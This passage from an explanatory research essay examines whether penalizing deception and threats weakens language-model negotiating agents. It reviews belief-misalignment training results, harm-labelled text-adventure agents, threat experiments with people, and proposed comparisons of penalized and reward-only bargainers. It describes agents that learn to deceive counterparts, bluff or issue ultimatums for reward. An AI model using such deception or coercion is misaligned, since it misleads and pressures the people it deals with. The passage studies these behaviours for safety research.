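Belief misalignment does detect a kind of bargaining deception that the sentence-by-sentence measures mostly miss. In a sample negotiation over a shared river, one country wants irrigation water above all, but it says that its farmers have moved to drought-resistant crops and that its real concern is hydropower. The other country believes this and lets it keep all its irrigation water. The falsehood count was only 0.20, while belief misalignment was 0.72.

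As a penalty, though, this measure discourages lies and also encourages the seller to volunteer unfavorable facts. Abdulhai and colleagues rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, and the raw scores in the house task generally lay between −1 and 0.5. If the rescaling was linear, a seller that left the buyer exactly as well informed as before would score 0.67. A seller that scored 0.49 would have left buyers slightly better informed on average, and could lower its score further by volunteering that there is no backyard.

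A bicycle buyer trained this way would have a reason to announce that it can pay 100, and few statements would do more to raise the price it pays. It could still make sincere threats, because they mislead no one. The amount this penalty weakens a bargainer is therefore a poor guide to how much a penalty on ultimatums would.

### Why the task reward fell

Abdulhai and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on the house task alone. It first imitated example dialogues. They then trained it further with one of three algorithms: PPO and REINFORCE, which are standard methods of reinforcement learning, or KTO, which learns from responses labeled as good or bad. The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations:

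| Training | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction-tuned model | 0.53 ± 0.21 | 0.49 ± 0.15 |
| Imitation | 0.52 ± 0.21 | 0.37 ± 0.18 |
| Imitation of filtered dialogues | 0.52 ± 0.15 | 0.25 ± 0.22 |
| KTO, for task reward alone | 0.40 ± 0.26 | 0.44 ± 0.22 |
| KTO, for less deception alone | 0.39 ± 0.27 | 0.28 ± 0.20 |
| KTO, for both | 0.41 ± 0.26 | 0.29 ± 0.20 |
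| REINFORCE, for less deception | 0.41 ± 0.23 | 0.20 ± 0.17 |
| PPO, for less deception | 0.40 ± 0.26 | 0.11 ± 0.21 |

The PPO model was by far the least deceptive. Its score of 0.11 was 77.6% below the instruction-tuned model's, and Abdulhai and colleagues say it achieved this "without significant sacrifice to task performance."

That claim is hard to accept because the task reward fell by about a quarter, from 0.53 to 0.40. The wide spreads show that individual conversations vary a lot, but averages over many conversations vary much less, so the spreads don't support the claim. If they describe differences between dialogues, a gap of 0.13 would be statistically significant with about 26 dialogues per model. The researchers set aside 2,400 dialogue pairs for evaluation.

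The fall is probably real, but the penalty may not have caused it. The KTO model trained for task reward alone, with nothing to discourage it from deceiving buyers, also scored 0.40. Every model trained beyond imitation scored between 0.39 and 0.41, whatever its goal. Something else about the later training may have made the sellers worse.

A PPO model trained only for task reward would have helped to settle this, but there wasn't one. It is also unclear how much the penalized PPO model was rewarded for doing its task well. The text describes a reward that combines task success with a penalty on deception, but the results label the model "min-deception", the same label as the KTO model trained only to deceive less. If that label is right, the seller got no reward for persuading anyone, and a lower task reward is to be expected.

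The three KTO models are easier to compare because they differ only in their training objectives. Adding the penalty to the task-reward objective cut deception from 0.44 to 0.29 and left the task reward about the same. But KTO training for task reward alone had lowered that reward from 0.52 after imitation to 0.40, so it probably had not taught the seller many profitable tricks for the penalty to remove.

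Filtered imitation gave the best combination of honesty and task reward. It roughly halved the instruction-tuned model's deception score while keeping the task reward at 0.52, so a seller in this task could be much more honest with almost no loss of reward. Instructing models to be truthful was less reliable, lowering belief misalignment in the same task for only two of the eight models tested.

The task also limits what we can learn about bargaining from these results, because the seller has no price to defend and no final offer to make. If a buyer wants a quiet street and the street is noisy, an honest seller should lose that visit, and a fall in reward would then be the right result. The task reward also doesn't simply count visits. In the dialogues the researchers generated for this task, buyers agreed to come only 19% of the time, while the average reward was 0.53.

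### The cost of avoiding harm in text adventures

Earlier work measured a similar loss of performance in games. Pan, Chan and colleagues (2023) created MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text adventures in which an agent reads a scene, chooses one of several written actions and collects points. Labels on the actions mark harms such as deception, manipulation, stealing and killing.

They also trained agents with an "artificial conscience," a program that predicts which actions are harmful. A reward-trained agent estimates the future points, Q, that each action will bring. During training, the conscience reduces that estimate for any action it flags:

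Q′ = Q − λ

This resembles the penalized reward R = U − λC, except that it acts on each choice instead of the final score.

Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, reran the comparison on ten of the games. They also tested their own method, which leaves a reward-trained agent as it is and steers it while it plays. At every choice, this method mixes the agent's preferences with those of a classifier that recognizes one kind of harm. Points are a percentage of those available, and violations are relative to an agent that chooses at random:

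| Agent | Points | Ethical violations |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 12.0 | 100 |
| Trained for points | 29.7 | 162 |
| Trained with the conscience | 27.7 | 106 |
| Trained for points, then steered (equal weights) | 15.6 | 100 |

The conscience removed about nine-tenths of the violations above the random level and lowered the score by about 7%. The exact drop is uncertain because the gap is two points and each agent played each game only ten times.

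Steering the finished agent led to about the same number of violations, but the agent lost nearly half its points. One likely reason is that an agent trained with a penalty can learn harmless ways to score, whereas steering only suppresses methods the agent has already learned. If the same holds for negotiation, a filter that blocks threats as the agent writes them may leave the owner with worse deals than a penalty during training would.

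Even so, a negotiator may lose more than these agents did. An agent in a text adventure can often reach its goal by another path, but a negotiator's gains come directly from the counterpart's concessions. None of the ten kinds of violation that Mujtaba and colleagues counted covers threats as such. Because the games have a fixed menu of actions, an agent can't invent a veiled version of a forbidden one, though it can still choose a different harm. When the researchers steered agents away from killing and physical harm, deception and spying tended to increase, perhaps because lying is often the milder alternative to violence in these games.

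### Whether threats pay

An agent that gives up threats loses only what the threats earned it. In the bicycle example, pressure raised the buyer's share from 50% to 75%, so a buyer who uses pressure earns more than the penalized buyer only if more than 64% of the negotiations still end in a sale.

*Resource Dilemma Games* (Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, 2016) describes a 1960 experiment in which the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Robert Krauss tested what happens when people have the means to threaten each other. The participants were pairs of women. One woman in each pair ran an imaginary trucking company called Acme, and the other ran one called Bolt. Each started with $4 and earned 60 cents per delivery, minus one cent for every second the trip took.

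The shortest route had a stretch with room for only one truck. If the two trucks met there, neither could get through until one backed up. Each player also had a long road to herself, but she lost 10 cents each time she took it, which implies a trip of about 70 seconds. The players could earn the most by taking turns on the short road.

In some pairs, one or both players controlled a gate across that road:

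| Gates | What happened |
|---|---|
| None | The players soon learned to share the road, and on average both made a profit |
| Acme only | Both did worse than players without gates, though Acme lost less than Bolt |
| Both | Both did worst of all, with long standoffs on the narrow road |

Acme's gate gave it an advantage over Bolt but left it poorer than it would have been without the gate. A trainer would conclude that the gate helped Acme if they measured the gap between the two sides, but that it hurt Acme if they measured Acme's own earnings. Someone testing a penalty should therefore report the agent's own return as well as its lead over the counterpart.

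Bolt did better when only Acme had a gate than when both did. This is some reassurance to an owner who worries that a penalized agent can't threaten back. In *The Face of Bargaining*, too, players had the most trouble agreeing when both could threaten and somewhat less when only one could. They maximized their payoffs only when neither could.

Later research weakens the case against threats. Players often learned to manage the gates and earned more as the game went on, according to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, which cites Shomer, Davis and Kelley (1966) and Lawler, Ford and Blegen (1988). An agent that trains on thousands of negotiations has far more time to learn this than Deutsch and Krauss's players did.

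A gate also differs from a verbal threat because a player could close it without warning, and closing it did the damage immediately. Its effects therefore combine those of making a threat and carrying it out. Verbal threats can work differently. In another laboratory game, which resembled the prisoner's dilemma, pairs who could send threats earned more than pairs who could send promises or no messages. In such a game, threatening to punish cheating can hold an agreement together, much as the prospect of retaliation did among the Diplomacy agents.

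*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that when language-model agents negotiated meeting times, breakdowns in the talks largely offset the gains from coercion.

Whether threats are profitable therefore depends a lot on the counterpart. A penalty on threats will cost the owner money when a seller gives in to them, but it could raise the agent's return when the counterpart leaves, as many people did when they faced the stubborn agents of 2017. An average over both kinds of counterpart might show no cost.

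### Three agents to compare

To measure how much penalizing ultimatums weakens an agent's bargaining, a trainer needs a third agent besides the reward-only and penalized ones. This harmless-phrase agent has the same λ subtracted from its reward whenever it uses a phrase that applies no pressure, such as "let me know what you think." All three should start from the same model and negotiate with the same sellers for the same number of iterations.

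The harmless phrase is there because any penalty can interfere with learning to bargain. In the earlier group of four, the dialogue with the best deal had an advantage of +1.34 without a penalty. If only that dialogue contained the harmless phrase, a λ of 0.4 would change its advantage to −1.34, and training would discourage the best bargaining in the group.

Suppose the reward-only agent's return is 0.60 and the penalized agent's is 0.48. If the harmless-phrase agent also gets 0.60, the loss comes from giving up ultimatums or something the judge model misclassified as ultimatums. If it gets 0.48 too, the penalty would have lowered the return by the same amount whatever it targeted. The trainer could then try a smaller λ, larger groups or a different algorithm before concluding that the agent bargains worse without threats and ultimatums.

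This only works if the two penalties are comparable. The harmless phrase should appear about as often as ultimatums do before training, and the detector should make about as many mistakes with it. Even then, the number of penalties can differ, because the agent can drop the harmless phrase without getting worse deals but may keep trying profitable ultimatums for hundreds of iterations. The trainer can keep the numbers similar by choosing a new harmless phrase whenever the agent stops using the old one.

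The comparison should use the agents' returns before any penalty is subtracted. Otherwise, an agent that bargains just as well but still occasionally triggers the detector will look slightly weaker than it is.

Each kind of agent also needs several training runs with different random seeds, the numbers that determine which negotiations and wordings the agent tries. Two runs with otherwise identical settings can produce agents that bargain differently. For example, one may find a good opening offer that the other never finds. Testing one agent in 10,000 negotiations gives a precise score for that agent but doesn't show how much scores vary between runs.

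If returns typically vary by 0.04 from run to run, about four runs of each kind would be enough to detect a loss of 0.12. Detecting a loss of 0.05 would take about eleven of each. Training a large model that many times takes a lot of computing, so a trainer may have to use a smaller model or settle for detecting only large losses.

### Sellers that reveal different weaknesses

All three kinds of agent should then face the same set of counterparts, each chosen to expose a different weakness:

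| Seller | What the trainer learns about the penalized buyer |
|---|---|
| The seller from training | What the penalty costs in familiar conditions |
| A program that responds only to offers | Whether it makes weaker offers |
| A seller who asks 95 but would take 75 | Whether it still refuses a bad price |
| A seller whose cost is above the buyer's limit | Whether it still walks away |
| Unfamiliar language models and people | Whether the cost is the same outside training |
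| A seller who makes threats | Whether it gives in too easily |

The seller program that responds only to offers is the best test of whether the penalized buyer's offers got worse along with the loss of its bluffs. Neither buyer can gain anything from saying "final offer" to this program, so if the penalized buyer does as well as the reward-only one, its offers are probably as good as ever, and what it lost with other sellers was the profit from its wording. If it does worse, it has also started to open too high or concede too quickly.

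Two sellers in the table test whether the penalty has made the buyer timid. One offers a bad price, and the other can't make a profit at any price the buyer can afford. The trainer should also check whether the buyer still says "I can't pay more than 100" when a seller asks for 110. If it has stopped saying this, it has probably learned to avoid all firm language, including the honest kind the owner wanted to keep.

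When the parties negotiate over several terms, the trainer can also check how much value their agreements waste. For each agreement, software can search for other terms that would benefit one side without hurting the other. If the penalized agent gets a smaller share but its agreements waste no more value than before, it is still good at finding trades. If they waste more, the penalty has damaged a skill that helps both sides.

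Testing with unfamiliar sellers matters because an agent trained only on reward may owe part of its advantage to the sellers it trained with, as Liu and colleagues' buyer perhaps did. If bluffing transfers to new sellers less well than making sensible offers does, the penalty will appear to weaken the agent a lot against the training seller but only a little against others. The reverse could happen if unfamiliar sellers are easier to bluff.

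### Counterparts that threaten

An agent that has learned not to make threats will still face people and machines that do. Training it to avoid confrontation might also teach it to give in when confronted. The trainer should compare how the three kinds of agent respond to the same threats. Liu and colleagues' hostile seller is a useful start, but it mixed threats with insults. A better test would include a polite threat, an insult without a threat, and a firm seller who neither threatens nor insults.

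*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* has a different purpose but offers a method for part of this test. A surrogate goal is an extra goal that an owner gives an agent to draw threats away from things the owner cares about. For example, a rival might threaten to spend $100 on advertisements attacking the owner's shop unless the agent gives up a contract. The owner could make the agent care just as much about preventing the rival from burning $100 of its own money. The rival could then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting the contract. If the agent refused and the rival carried out the threat, the shop would be unharmed.

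This only helps if the rival believes that the agent responds to both threats in the same way. The researchers tried to produce that behavior in language models, using 101 scenarios that each contained an ordinary threat and a matching threat to burn money. Fine-tuning and a multi-step procedure both worked well, and much better than a prompt explaining the idea. In the procedure, the model first decided whether a message threatened to burn money, then rewrote any such message as an ordinary threat and answered the rewritten version. This procedure had the fewest side effects.

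The study's test for side effects would suit a penalized negotiator well. It measured how often each model gave in to each threat, using 20 responses per scenario, and compared the rates before and after the change. Comparing each scenario separately is better than comparing overall averages, because an agent that now yields to serious threats and resists trivial ones could have the same average as before.

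The researchers also included pointless threats, such as a rival's promise to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. In early tests, even strong models often gave in to these as readily as to real threats, and the researchers had to add instructions to prevent this. A trainer should check a buyer trained with the penalty for the same weakness. If it starts paying more whenever a seller says "or else," it is responding to the wording rather than to any harm the seller could do.

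The models in these experiments hadn't been trained as negotiators, and they could only give in or refuse. A bicycle buyer can also ignore the threat and repeat its offer, ask what the seller wants, or leave. The trainer should record the final price as well as whether the buyer gave in, because a buyer that refuses a demand for 95 and then quickly offers 90 has barely resisted.
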